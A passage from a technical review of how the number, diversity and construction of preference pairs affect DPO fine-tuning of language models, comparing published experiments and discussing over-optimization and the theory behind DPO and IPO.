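The full set may also have done worse in *Insights into Alignment* because the run was too long for its settings. At every size, Saeidi and colleagues trained for one epoch in batches of 8 with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The full set then takes about 7,900 updates, 16 times as many as with the usual batch of 128, while 1,000 pairs take 125. Lambert and colleagues once ran ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback with the same learning rate and β for about 6,000 updates (three epochs in batches of 32), and their benchmark average fell from 55.7 to 55.2. A larger batch might have removed the decline that Saeidi and colleagues saw on the full set.

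Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, found that a similar model's score rose with the number of pairs. They pooled three public datasets into 84,060 pairs and used 80% of them, or 67,248 pairs, for training. They trained OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a Mistral model already tuned to follow instructions, on random subsets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the training pairs. The smallest subset had about 13,450 pairs. They ran the whole procedure with three random seeds, and a judge compared each of the 15 resulting models with the starting model on MT-Bench. The score was the percentage of comparisons the DPO model won minus the percentage it lost.

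This score generally rose with the number of pairs, though it dipped at 60% of the data before recovering. It peaked at 19.1 points and averaged 15.4. Bernardelle and Demartini treat the dip as a sign that some subsets of pairs are worse than others. Two of the three runs followed similar paths, with a correlation of 0.94.

The evidence for a real dip is weak, however. The p-value they report for that correlation, 0.006, fits six data points, not five, so they seem to have counted the common starting point at zero, which makes any two rising curves look more alike. MT-Bench is also a small test. If 60% of its 160 turns had a clear winner, the score from a single run would have a standard error of about 6 points, so only quite a deep dip could be detected with confidence.

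Their comparison between datasets may be more informative. Models trained only on the UltraFeedback part, which had 50,880 training pairs, improved by 7.6 points on average, and those trained on just 6,048 conversational pairs improved by 4.9. Models trained on the pooled set improved by 15.4, although it was only a third larger than the UltraFeedback part. The variety of the pairs seems to have mattered more than their number, as Im and Li's theory would suggest, but the test is noisy enough that the true difference could be much smaller.

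Lambert and colleagues trained DPO models on larger sets. When every pair had its own prompt, scores on several benchmarks improved noticeably as the sets grew. Adding more pairs for the same prompts did not have this effect. They concluded that it was worth building much larger mixes than most public sets offered, so their final mixes contained 271,409 and 334,302 pairs.

The 8B mix contains about 116,000 pairs with prompts reused from the SFT stage, 96,000 meant to teach the model to follow precise instructions, and 42,000 from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. Most of the remaining 17,000 or so come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For the 70B model, the team dropped one set of 19,890 instruction-following pairs and added 82,783 more from WildChat.

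Compared with DPO on UltraFeedback alone, the final mixes raised the benchmark average by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 points at 70B. The mixes had four or five times as many pairs, but the pairs were also newer and better, so the gains may not be due to quantity alone. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the 70B model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers come from models weaker than it.

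They chose the mixes that gave the best average score while doing well on targeted skills, regardless of size. When they added the 82,783 WildChat pairs to the best trial mix for the 8B model, the model's average score fell from 62.3 to 61.6, and they left those pairs out. The difference is small, but it shows that a mix of 271,409 pairs could score higher than a larger one that was already available.

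### Flat and steep curves below 50,000 pairs

*Triple Preference Optimization* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) presents a rival method to DPO and includes what may be the most useful of the smaller experiments. It tested DPO as a baseline at four sizes, from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs. The researchers applied SFT to a pretrained Llama 3 model using the best answers in UltraFeedback, then ran DPO on other answers to the same prompts. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 32.9% with 5,000 pairs to 48.0% with 20,000, then fell to 45.1% with 40,000.

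But the SFT data grew along with the preference data, so each DPO run began from a different model. The same paper reports two further runs that kept the number of pairs at 10,000 and enlarged only the SFT set. Putting the two experiments together separates the effects:

| SFT examples | Preference pairs | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 32.9 | 27.1 | 5.5 | below 0.5 |
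| 10,000 | 10,000 | 36.7 | 28.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 49.8 | 35.8 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 48.0 | 35.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 46.8 | 32.3 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 45.1 | 33.5 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

Almost all of the apparent benefit of going beyond 10,000 pairs came from better SFT. With 20,000 SFT examples, doubling the pairs from 10,000 to 20,000 lowered GSM8K by 1.8 points and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 0.1. With 40,000 SFT examples, quadrupling the pairs lowered GSM8K by 1.7 points and raised MMLU-Pro by 1.2. Neither GSM8K change reaches the roughly 2.7 points needed to distinguish it from noise. Arena-Hard scores fell in both cases. The drop from 7.1 to 2.0 is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, though a second training run might have produced a smaller drop.

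In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), Huang, Lin and colleagues also included a DPO baseline at several dataset sizes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot, and tested it on SysBench, which has 500 conversations of five turns each. The table gives the share of individual constraints the model satisfied, the share of turns in which it satisfied all of them, and a score for how long it kept this up from the first turn.

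| Pairs | Constraints satisfied | Turns fully correct | Consistency across turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.9 | 55.9 | 28.6 |
| 5,000 | 80.6 | 66.7 | 40.4 |
| 15,000 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 40.5 |
| 20,000 | 80.3 | 66.8 | 40.4 |

The first 5,000 pairs raised the share of fully correct turns by almost 11 points, and the next 15,000 added nothing measurable. This may not hold for pairs built from new prompts, because Huang and colleagues got more pairs by sampling more answers to the conversations they already had. Also, with 2,500 test turns, a gain of 1 or 2 points could easily go undetected.

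The same thing seems to happen with far smaller sets of pairs. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compared 65, 97 and 325 pairs for teaching a small model to write sonnets. The two smaller sets improved a text-overlap score by less than 0.3 points. The largest, which had several rejected continuations for each of 65 prompts, brought no improvement.

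*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports a much steeper curve, again for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It tests whether a model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when a user argues against it for three turns. In one training set, called Resist, almost all pairs reward keeping a correct answer against misleading arguments. The results below are for questions from MMLU-Pro.

| Pairs | Correct answers given up after misleading arguments | Wrong answers corrected after sound arguments |
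|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| 5,404 | 72.1% | 92.3% |
| 10,764 | 24.2% | 50.2% |
| 16,124 | 11.5% | 27.6% |
| 21,441 | 9.5% | 21.0% |
| 25,610 | 6.6% | 14.4% |

Most of the improvement in the middle column comes by 16,000 pairs, and the last 9,500 add another 5 points. The right-hand column falls almost as fast as the middle one improves. None of the pairs rewarded accepting a sound argument, so training on more of them mainly produced a model that hardly ever changed its answer.

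A second set, called Holistic, added pairs that reward accepting sound arguments. With this set, the share of correct answers the model gave up fell much more slowly, from 84.3% at 10,234 pairs to 74.0% at 30,530 and 73.5% at 48,332. The model kept accepting about nine sound corrections in ten. Both sets show diminishing returns, but the level at which the curve flattens depends on what the pairs reward. More Holistic pairs would probably not have made the model nearly as resistant as the Resist pairs did.

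### Above 500,000 pairs

A search found no controlled DPO sweeps above 500,000 pairs. Single runs at that scale show that DPO can work with that many pairs, but not how many of them it needed.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes the largest of these datasets, about 850,000 pairs used to train a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The developers built the pairs from answers by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and their own model, with GPT-4o as the judge. When DPO on these pairs directly followed SFT, the Arena-Hard score rose from 56.7 to 69.8 and MMLU-Pro from 61.9 to 67.2, while MATH rose only from 77.1 to 77.6. IFEval fell from 66.2 to 63.0, and DROP, a reading test, fell from 82.8 to 71.8.

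We can't tell from this how a tenth of the pairs would have performed. The large gain on Arena-Hard should also be read with some caution, since a GPT-4 model judged both the training pairs and the benchmark, as the developers point out. The finished model also had an earlier round of DPO, using pairs that differ in a single token chosen for its large effect on whether the answer is correct. That round alone brought the MATH score to 80.5, well above the score reached with the 850,000 ordinary pairs.

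In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) trained 7B and 8B models on 614,000 pairs from six sources, with ordinary DPO as a baseline. They report that DPO needed 2.0 billion training tokens (the word fragments that models process) to reach a 60% win rate on a dialogue test, 3.6 billion to reach 65%, and 5.0 billion to reach 67%. Each additional percentage point took about 0.3 billion tokens between 60% and 65%, and about 0.7 billion between 65% and 67%.

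These figures describe diminishing returns from training longer on the same pairs. Going by the average lengths that Abas and colleagues report, one pass over all 614,000 pairs comes to between 130 and 170 million tokens. Even the 60% target would then take at least eleven passes, and the 67% target about thirty. The figures do not show what a second set of 614,000 pairs would have added.

### Why the curves disagree

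| Study | Starting model | Pair counts | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Insights into Alignment* | Mistral 7B after SFT | up to 63,000 | Best at 1,000 to 10,000, then lower |
| Bernardelle and Demartini | OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 13,450 to 67,248 | Rising but uneven, with a dip at 60% |
| Lambert and colleagues | Llama 3.1 after SFT | growing sets of unique prompts; final mixes of 271,409 and 334,302 | Rising on several benchmarks |
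| *Triple Preference Optimization* | Llama 3 after SFT | 5,000 to 40,000 | Rising with more SFT data; mostly flat from 10,000 without it |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 to 20,000 | Flat |
| *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Resist | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,404 to 25,610 | Steep to 16,000, then flattening |
| *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Holistic | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10,234 to 48,332 | Gently improving to 30,000, then flat |

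Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. If the gain from DPO grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, as Aouad and colleagues propose for reward optimization in general, then going from 5,000 to 20,000 pairs should increase it by only 8%. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the first 5,000 pairs added 10.8 points, so the next 15,000 should have added about 0.9, which was too little for their test to detect. Over the fivefold range that Bernardelle and Demartini covered, the gain should also have grown by about 8%, or between 1 and 2 points on a measure with a standard error of several points. A flat curve over a narrow range is therefore to be expected even if more pairs always help a little. By the same reasoning, a steep rise or fall over such a range probably has some cause other than the amount of information in the pairs.

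The starting model is one such cause. The most direct evidence is in *Triple Preference Optimization*, where ten thousand extra SFT examples raised GSM8K scores more than any number of extra pairs did. An existing dataset can also be less useful for a strong starting model, if the chosen answers are no better than what the model already writes. That would be consistent with the 70B model's larger gain from replacing UltraFeedback. Results from a lightly trained Mistral model in 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to how many pairs a current model needs.

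How preference pairs are built can matter more than a large change in their number. *AIR* (2025) kept the count at 14,000 and improved how the pairs were built in steps, starting from the SFT model of *Tülu 3*. A simpler way of scoring the answers added 1.8 points to the benchmark average, and choosing pairs whose answers both had high scores added 1.6. With better-chosen prompts and other changes to the pairs, the total gain was 5.3 points. Lambert and colleagues gained 1.8 to 3.3 points over UltraFeedback with four or five times as many pairs. The two papers average different benchmarks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that results from poorly built pairs can level off well below what the same number of good pairs would achieve.

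Comparing public datasets of different sizes does not produce a scaling curve, since a larger set might do better because of its contents. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained the same two models on five such datasets under fixed settings, which makes for a much fairer comparison than results from separate papers. The sets range from about 10,000 pairs to nearly 273,000, but they also differ in purpose. One consists entirely of code, and two concentrate on helpfulness.

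Noise also accounts for part of the disagreement. In the table, only Bernardelle and Demartini's sweep reports several seeds at every size, and its three runs diverged noticeably in the middle of the range. MT-Bench, which three of the studies rely on, is imprecise for comparing models this close in quality. If GPT-4's grades for single questions have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 80 questions has a standard error of about 0.2, and two models' averages have to differ by more than 0.4 for the difference to be clear. In *Triple Preference Optimization*, the rise from 5.5 to 6.3 exceeds that threshold, but the rise from 6.3 to 6.6 does not.

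The learning rate may be the most neglected factor. Huang and colleagues and *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* used the same starting model and training software, and both used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. But Huang and colleagues set the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁴, 500 times the 10⁻⁶ used in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. At the lower rate, 5,404 pairs in batches of 8 amount to fewer than 700 very small updates, which may have been too little training. If so, the model may still have been learning a simple rule during the steep part of the Resist curve, and a higher learning rate or a few more epochs might have achieved the same result with 5,000 pairs. At the higher rate, the first 5,000 pairs may have been enough to take the model as far as pairs of that kind could. The tasks also differ, so the learning rate may not be the whole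 explanation.

Most of these experiments kept one learning rate for all sizes, or do not say that they retuned it. *Triple Preference Optimization*, which reports tuning the settings for each method, is an exception. Retuning can decide the outcome. Lambert and colleagues tried two mixes on their 70B model at several learning rates, one a smaller mix of four sources and the other their final 70B mix:

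| Learning rate | Smaller mix | Final 70B mix |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.2 | 74.4 |

The smaller mix scores 1.6 points higher than the larger one at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but 3.2 points lower at the lower rate. If the team had compared the mixes only at the higher rate, it would have concluded that the extra pairs hurt performance.

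## New prompts compared with more pairs for the same prompts

A team with four scored answers to each of 64,000 prompts can add to its preference data in three ways. It can collect new prompts, which also need new answers and scores. It can form more pairs from its existing answers, since K answers to a prompt give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or six when K is four. It can also sample more answers to the same prompts and pair only the best with the worst, which changes the answers in the pairs but not the number of pairs.

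| Preference set | Unique prompts | Answers to generate and score | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers, one pair per prompt | 64,000 | 256,000 | 64,000 |
| Four answers, all six pairs | 64,000 | 256,000 | 384,000 |
| Twenty answers, best against worst | 64,000 | 1,280,000 | 64,000 |
| New prompts, four answers, one pair each | 384,000 | 1,536,000 | 384,000 |

Re-pairing takes by far the least work, because it needs no new answers or scores. But the model may not learn anything from the added pairs.

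### Why pairs for one prompt overlap

The six pairs formed from four answers to one prompt are not independent, because each answer appears in three of them and a single ranking of the answers determines all six labels. Four answers have 24 possible rankings, so the six labels contain at most 4.6 bits of information, whereas the labels of six pairs from six different prompts can contain 6 bits.

In DPO the overlap also affects the gradient directly. Suppose that A, B and C are three answers to one prompt, from best to worst. The implicit reward is a score for a single answer, so the margins add up:

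margin(A over C) = margin(A over B) + margin(B over C)

Once the policy has a margin of 2 on each of the first two pairs, it has a margin of 4 on the pair A and C, even if it has never trained on that pair. The pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, so training on it barely changes the policy.

Repeating answers across pairs can also do harm. Four answers to a prompt make six pairs, and each answer appears in three of them, so one epoch on all six pairs resembles three epochs on the answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which used four to nine answers per prompt, the reward model quickly overfit when trained for more than one epoch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that shuffling a prompt's correlated comparisons into the dataset has a similar effect. The usual remedy is to keep a prompt's comparisons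 in one batch and average their losses, so that each prompt counts once. A batch in the 2022 work held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained reward models on groups of five rated hypotheses and left out some of the ten possible pairs in each group to prevent overfitting. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) replaces the separate pairs with one comparison between a set of good answers and a set of bad ones. DPO is the special case with one answer in each set.

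### Re-pairing the same answers

Lambert and colleagues enlarged UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and 383,000 by forming more pairs from the responses to the same prompts. Models trained on the largest set did about as well on average as those trained on the smallest, and scores on DROP, GSM8K and AlpacaEval fell slightly as the number of duplicated prompts grew. Because larger sets of unique prompts had brought noticeable gains, the team concluded that adding new prompts and mixing the data well is more useful than adding pairs for the same prompts.

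The flat average alone is weak evidence against re-pairing. In one of the team's runs, a full epoch on UltraFeedback raised the benchmark average by only 1.6 points. Under the square-root-log law, going from 64,000 to 383,000 fully independent pairs should increase that gain by about 8%, or 0.1 points, which is too small to detect. The case against re-pairing therefore depends on the contrast with the unique-prompt sets, where results did improve.

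The added pairs were probably also worse than the original ones. A common rule, which Lambert and colleagues follow in their pipeline, takes the highest-rated answer as chosen and a random lower-rated one as rejected. Of the six possible pairs from four answers, only three have the best answer as chosen, while two have the second-best and one has the third-best. The set of 383,000 contains nearly every possible pair, so it also can't have left out many pairs with similar ratings.

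The quality of the chosen answer matters a good deal. *AIR* compared pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 with pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less, while controlling the gap between chosen and rejected answers. Training on the higher-scoring pairs gave results that were 9.35 points better overall and 17.1 points better on Arena-Hard. Some or all of the slight losses from re-pairing could therefore come from weaker pairs rather than from repeating prompts.

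The developers of the Ling models made more preference pairs by sampling new answers to old prompts at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random the answers are. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that the extra pairs did not necessarily improve DPO and recommends diverse, unique prompts. One possible reason is that new answers from the same model resemble the old ones. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), reward models learned more from comparing answers to different prompts than answers to the same prompt, and the advantage was significant when the same-prompt answers lacked diversity. Ordinary DPO can't use comparisons across prompts, because the Z(x) term cancels only when both answers are to the same prompt.

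A prompt that is new to DPO may still have been used in SFT. Lambert and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts the model had seen during SFT with unseen prompts from the same sources. The unseen prompts gave slightly better results, but the best mix contained both.

The sonnet experiment in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* is a similar comparison at a tiny scale. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, continues Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. In each pair, the chosen answer is Shakespeare's continuation and the rejected answer is the model's.

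| Pairs | Unique prompts | Seen during SFT | Change in text-overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65 | No | +0.28 |
| 325 | 65 | No | 0 |
| 97 | 97 | Yes | +0.19 |

The researchers attribute the result with 325 pairs to repeating the prompts with slightly different rejected answers, which they say reinforced too narrow a set. All five pairs for a prompt also had the same chosen answer, so the extra pairs added no new examples of good writing.

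More training steps don't obviously explain the failure. With batches of 8, the run with 65 pairs reached its best score after about 36 updates, and the run with 325 pairs had made 41 by the end of its first epoch. The result agrees with the larger experiments but adds little support to them, because the scores were noisy and the development set had only 12 sonnets. When the researchers evaluated an unchanged SFT model with 20 random seeds, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.28, as large as the biggest gain in the table.

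### The best and worst of many answers

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, studied what happens when a team samples more answers and still makes only one pair per prompt. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and four starting models, two Llama and two Mistral. For each prompt, the model wrote between 5 and 200 answers, a reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct they also tried 400 answers. Baseline runs with two answers per prompt complete the curve for that model:

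| Answers per prompt | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.8 |
| 2 | 31.9 |
| 5 | 45.2 |
| 20 | 46.9 |
| 60 | 43.0 |
| 400 | 42.0 |

Increasing the number of answers from two to five raised the win rate by 13 points without adding prompts or pairs. Beyond 20 answers, the win rate fell. The 4.9-point drop from the peak exceeds the 3.5 points needed for a clear difference, although choosing the peak after seeing the results exaggerates the drop somewhat. The other three models also showed no lasting gain beyond five answers. One fluctuated, and another improved slightly before declining.

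Xiao and colleagues explain the decline by the distribution of rewards. The scores of many answers to one prompt roughly follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For large n, the best of n answers lies near μ + σ√(2 log n) and the worst near μ − σ√(2 log n), so the gap between them keeps growing:

gap ≈ 2σ√(2 log n)

The expected gap is actually about 2.3 standard deviations for five answers and about 5.9 for 400. Xiao and colleagues put this gap into the logistic function of the DPO loss and conclude that the learning signal saturates, so the model overfits to outliers.

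The argument needs an extra step, because DPO uses only the label, not the reward model's scores. Every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, however large the gap in reward. The policy probably learns to separate extreme pairs sooner, and their weights then fall. The training curves fit this explanation. Of the six pairings the team plotted, best against worst reached the lowest loss but didn't give the best win rate. Also, the model writes an answer as bad as the worst of 400 only about once in 400 attempts, so making such answers even rarer can hardly improve a typical answer.

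To find a better pairing, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These form 21 possible pairs, and the team trained all four models on each, 84 policies in total. Rejecting the answer near μ − 2σ usually worked best, with the chosen answer at μ + 2σ or at the maximum. The experiment with 400 answers gives the clearest picture of the effect of the rejected answer. The chosen answer here is always the best of the 400:

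| Rejected answer | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 |
| Near μ − 2σ | 49.1 |
| Near μ − σ | 48.3 |
| Near μ | 48.2 |
| Near μ + σ | 42.3 |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.4 |

Xiao and colleagues call the position μ − 2σ crucial, but in this table the differences between positions from μ − 2σ up to the mean are within the noise. It seems enough to avoid outliers at the low end and answers almost as good as the chosen one at the high end.

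In practice, they pair the best of all n answers, as the chosen answer, with the worst of five random answers, as the rejected one. They present the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ), though in a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below it. With this method, the win rate rose fairly steadily on all four models as the number of answers increased from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200.

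The gain is modest for the amount of sampling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 3.9 points higher with 400 answers per prompt and the rejected one near μ − 2σ than with five answers and ordinary pairing. *SimPO* had already reported 48.2% for DPO with five answers per prompt on the same starting model, only 0.9 points below the 400-answer result. Better settings with five answers might therefore have achieved most of the improvement.

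### Whether prompts are the real unit of scale

If the number of prompts determined what DPO can gain, then a team with a fixed labelling budget should spread it over as many prompts as possible. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They reduced the number of prompts as they increased the number of answers per prompt, and trained on one best-against-worst pair for each prompt. A reward model supplied the labels, and a different one judged the win rate against the SFT model. The results are averages of three runs on a general instruction set, AlpacaFarm, and on two sets of human dialogues:

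| Prompts used | Answers per prompt | Labelling cost | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 1 | 57.1 | 61.5 | 68.3 |
| Half | 4 | 1 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| A quarter | 8 | 1 | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| 1/64 | 128 | 1 | 52.9 | not tested | not tested |
| All | 128 | 64 | 67.3 | 64.9 | 72.4 |

Training on half the prompts, and so half the pairs, worked at least as well as training on the full set at the same cost. On AlpacaFarm and helpfulness, even a quarter of the prompts was enough. On harmlessness, results were worse with a quarter, which Jinnai and Honda tentatively attribute to a greater need for variety. With one sixty-fourth of the prompts, most of the gain on AlpacaFarm disappeared. But for a given number of epochs, the model also gets one sixty-fourth of the updates, so it may have had too little training as well as too few prompts.

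In the last row, 128 answers per prompt clearly beat two. This does not necessarily contradict the decline that Xiao and colleagues found, since their model also did far better with 400 answers than with two. Jinnai and Honda did not try 5 or 20 answers with all the prompts, so they could have missed a peak in between.

Under the square-root-log law, cutting the number of prompts from 10,000 to 5,000, with one pair each, should reduce the gain by only about 4%. A somewhat better pair for each remaining prompt can easily make up for that, so these results don't show that prompts are unimportant.

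Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, reached the strongest conclusion against measuring the size of a dataset by its number of prompts. They compared three datasets of 48,000 answers each: 24,000 prompts with two answers per prompt, 16,000 with three and 12,000 with four. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with PRO, a method that learns from a whole ranking of answers at once. The average reward scores were 53.8, 54.7 and 55.3, so fewer prompts with more answers each did better. Every run had 4,000 training steps, so longer training does not explain the difference.

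The same experiment with SFT instead of DPO helps to explain the result. SFT used only the top-ranked answer to each prompt and made no comparisons, yet its score rose even more, from 52.6 to 54.2 and 55.1. Much of the benefit of extra answers therefore seems to come from having a better one to imitate. Re-pairing UltraFeedback could not provide that benefit, because the best of the four answers to each prompt stays the same however many pairs a team forms.

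*ALMA* (2024) suggests that, for a fixed sampling budget, the balance between prompts and answers per prompt can vary widely without much effect. The paper compared 25,000 prompts with 400 answers each, 50,000 with 200, and 100,000 with 100. The scores were 7.88, 7.89 and 7.80. Like Song and colleagues' second experiment, this one used SFT on the best answers.

Better pairs added 13 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the prompts and the number of pairs were fixed, so the failures of re-pairing and best-against-worst sampling don't show that the effective size of a preference set is just its number of prompts. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that 383,000 pairs built from four answers to each of 64,000 prompts are less useful than 383,000 pairs that each have their own prompt. The reward-model experiment by Aouad and colleagues can't show whether new prompts help more than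 extra pairs for the same prompts, because it kept 300 pairs per prompt throughout and grew only by adding prompts.

A fair test would compare, for example, 60,000 prompts with one pair each and 10,000 prompts with six pairs each, using different answers in every pair, equally good chosen answers and the same number of updates. None of the DPO experiments above does this. Some developers limit the number of pairs they make from each prompt. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four answers per prompt and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, adding a second rejected answer only when several tied for the lowest score.

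## Why more pairs can make the model worse

In some of the experiments above, scores fell as the dataset grew, although pairs that only repeat what a model already knows should leave its scores unchanged. A fall can begin before training has used every pair once. The main suspected cause is over-optimization, in which the policy keeps improving on the training signal while its answers get worse.

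### How a run passes its best point

At first, the model writes better answers as the margin between chosen and rejected answers widens. But the loss keeps falling however wide the margin becomes. The gradient from each pair shrinks but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margin on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

Wider margins require larger changes in the policy. With β at 0.1, a margin of 6 means that the log probabilities of the two answers have moved apart by 60 since the start of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the KL penalty applies to answers that the policy writes, so it penalizes drift in whatever the policy currently produces. DPO computes log ratios only for the answers in the dataset, so it does not directly limit drift in other answers.

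Much of the probability can therefore end up on answers that no pair covers. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and that the only pair prefers A to B. Both policies below make A 100 times as likely as B, so their DPO loss is exactly the same:

| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (in no pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 80% | 0.8% | 19.2% |
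| Runaway policy | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% |

If C is a bad answer, the runaway policy is nearly useless, but the data provide no way to distinguish the two. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* proves more generally that, under conditions that conflicting labels can satisfy, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while giving probability to answers outside the dataset. In the paper's experiment, when a small network was trained on a single pair of three-step action sequences, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences that were not in the pair. Real prompts have so many more possible answers that even a million pairs cover almost none of them.

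However, a fall in the probability of the chosen answers doesn't reliably mean the model is getting worse. In the same paper's language-model runs, win rates first rose as the chosen answers became less likely, and dropped only after a certain point.

The policy learns surface features along with quality, and length is the best documented. An answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so the same small change in every token's log probability adds up to more in a longer answer. If the policy raises each token's log probability by 0.05, a chosen answer of 400 tokens gains 20 and a rejected answer of 100 tokens gains 5. With β at 0.1, the margin widens by 1.5, even though the policy has learned nothing about quality. Dividing each log ratio by the answer's length removes this advantage.

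Park and colleagues had earlier found that answers kept getting longer throughout DPO training, while the true win rate stopped improving after a certain point. But length probably isn't the whole cause of the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports a regression of the policy's log ratios on answer length, in which length explained more of the variation in small models and in runs that had stayed close to the reference model. The policy seems to learn to write longer answers early, well before it drifts furthest from the reference model. Adding a length penalty to the loss changed the curves but did not remove the decline, and may have made it steeper.

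Drift can also damage skills that the pairs don't cover. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained a model with SFT on mathematics and common-sense questions, then with DPO on human dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. After DPO, the model's scores on GSM8K, MATH and the common-sense test HellaSwag dropped significantly, which a chat win rate would not have shown.

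### Labels that look certain

The β in the DPO loss is meant to limit how far the model drifts from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that β can lose this effect when preferences are certain or nearly certain.

In the Bradley-Terry model, one answer always beats another only if its reward is infinitely higher. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Dividing an infinite reward gap by β leaves it infinite, so the losing answer gets a probability of zero whatever the value of β.

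Few real preferences are that certain, but the data can make them look so. Suppose that 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The true reward lead is then log 4, or about 1.39. Most datasets hold only one label for any given pair of answers, so the observed preference is either 100% or 0%. If the reference model gives A and B 50% each and the single label favours A, the best policies are as follows:

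| β | A's probability, from the true 80% preference | A's probability, DPO with one label | A's probability, IPO with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 100% | 73% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 62% |
| 5 | 57% | 100% | 52% |

In the second column, raising β from 0.5 to 5 keeps the policy much closer to the reference model, as it should. With a single label favouring A, DPO raises A's probability to 100% at both values of β. One time in five, the label would favour B instead, and DPO would reduce the probability of A, the better answer, to zero.

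Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO as an alternative. Its loss is smallest when the log ratios of the two answers differ by 1/(2β) and rises if the gap grows beyond that, so every pair has a finite target.

They tested both methods on problems with three or four possible answers, training for 18,000 updates in the three-answer cases. At every β they tried, DPO pushed the probability of an answer that won all its comparisons towards 1 and the probability of one that never won towards 0. These toy problems involve no language model, and in practice DPO runs stop long before probabilities become this extreme. The paper mentions early stopping as a remedy.

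Language models also share parameters across prompts, so the labels on similar pairs partly average out. If a dataset has 100 comparisons much like the one between A and B, about 20 will have the opposite label, which keeps the margins finite. More pairs of the same kind should therefore weaken the effect. The argument explains why training for a long time on sparse labels is dangerous, but it doesn't show that a larger dataset is harmful in itself.

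A finite target, like the one IPO uses, may not prevent the decline either. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, IPO's scores fell on the same mathematics and common-sense tests as DPO's.

### Win rates that peak a quarter of the way through

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports the first systematic measurement of the problem. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, at seven values of β each, training for one epoch in batches of 128. At four points during training and again at the end, GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

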